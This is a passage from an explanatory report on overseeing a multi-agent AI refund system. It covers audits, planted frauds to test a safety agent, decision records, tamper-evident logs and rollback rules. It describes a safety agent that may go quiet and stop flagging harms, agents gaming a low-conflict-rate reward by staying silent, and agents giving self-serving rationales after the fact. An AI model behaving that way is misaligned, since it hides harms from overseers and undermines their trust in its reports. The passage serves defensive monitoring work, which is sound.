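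A falling conflict rate may mean that the agents have improved or that they have stopped objecting. If the safety agent's objections drop from 67 to 34 a day, it may still be catching 18 harmful proposals and raising only 16 false alarms, which would be excellent. Or it may be catching only 9 and raising 25 false alarms, in which case the extra missed harms would cost the retailer nearly 900 units a day. The conflict rate would be almost the same in both cases.

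An audit of undisputed proposals can tell these cases apart. Suppose the advisory agent hasn't changed. A random sample of 1,000 undisputed proposals would then include about one harmful proposal if the safety agent has improved, and about five if it has gone quiet. The audit would cost about 1,000 units, little more than one day of the extra losses. The auditor needs evidence the agents didn't have, such as a call to the customer, or the auditor may repeat their mistakes.

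A cheaper check is to slip 20 known frauds into the safety agent's queue, with payment disabled. The agent should flag about 18 if it is working and about 9 if it has started flagging too few. This covers only frauds the retailer already knows about, so the random audits should continue.

The retailer should not reward agents for a low conflict rate, since the easiest way for them to earn the reward is to stay silent about conflicts. Reid and colleagues similarly advise against using the scores from safety monitors to train the agents being monitored.

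### Tracing a failure and watching the reviewers

Once an audit finds a bad payment, someone has to work out what caused it. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues give three reasons this is hard. Each agent holds only part of the history, so no single record may show what happened. Even a complete record may not make the decisive step obvious. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems, but in the last case the investigator can only attribute the harm to the agents as a group.

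Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can produce decisions faster than people can check them. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent per case and the share of planted errors the reviewer catches. If the load gets too high, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. At the refund desk, planted errors would also test the assumption in Turan's model that reviewers tire.

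The report also suggests testing reviewers by giving them a finished case and asking them to reconstruct what happened and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who can't do this for the coffee machine refund probably didn't understand the case when approving it. The report offers these measures as guidance and doesn't test how well they work.

### What a decision record must contain

The gate should record every decision, including undisputed ones, before the executor acts on it. In the system studied in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), each record holds the input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches the record to its request. An auditor also needs the policy clauses behind the decision and links to the other agents' records, both of which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes.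 The refund desk should add each agent's answer and the time it arrived, the models and prompts in use, any human decision, and the payment receipt.

The agents' explanations also belong in the record, but only as claims. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that an agent's own rationale is often the most detailed account of a decision and also the least reliable. Rerunning the decision on the saved inputs is a better check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes such a rerun from asking a model afterwards why it acted, which may only produce a plausible story.

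A missing record should count against the system. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an auditor can check a claim only if it specifies the policy version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and the rule for judging them. "Every refund paid in March met version 7 of the policy" could qualify, but "our refund desk is safe" specifies none of these. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor has to call the claim undecidable unless other records disprove it. The gate should therefore refuse to pay when it can't save a record.

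The retailer should also keep a separate copy of the log's latest entry. Chen and colleagues made 1,332 deliberate changes to their logs, such as deleting or swapping entries, and their software detected all of them when it had such a copy. Without one, it accepted all 144 logs that were missing their final entries.

### Changing the rule and changing it back

Like the safety agent's settings, the rule should change only when two people agree, and one of them should be the person responsible for the retailer's losses. A new model or prompt for the adjudicator counts as a rule change, because a few lines of instructions altered the simulated surgeons' decisions so much. Before a changed rule takes effect, it should pass the test table and be run on recorded disputes to show the retailer which decisions would differ.

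The retailer should decide in advance which test results would make it reverse the change, because waiting for confirmed losses would take too long. It should reverse the change if even one payment goes through in a test where it should be blocked, or if the safety agent flags fewer than 15 of the 20 planted frauds. An agent that still caught 90% of frauds would flag that few by chance only about 1% of the time.

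A limit on false blocks is also necessary, but it has to suit the work. Ma and colleagues accept a repair only if the workflow keeps at least 95% of its earlier task performance. At the refund desk, that standard would let false blocks rise from about 2.5 a day to 51, more than the original safety veto caused. A limit of five a day, averaged over a week, would be more sensible.

The employee on duty should be able to restore the last tested version of the rule alone, because a delay could do more harm than an unnecessary reversal. Restoring the old rule doesn't recover money already paid or help customers already refused. Someone should therefore use the version numbers in the records to find every decision made under the faulty rule and check those that the old rule would have decided differently.
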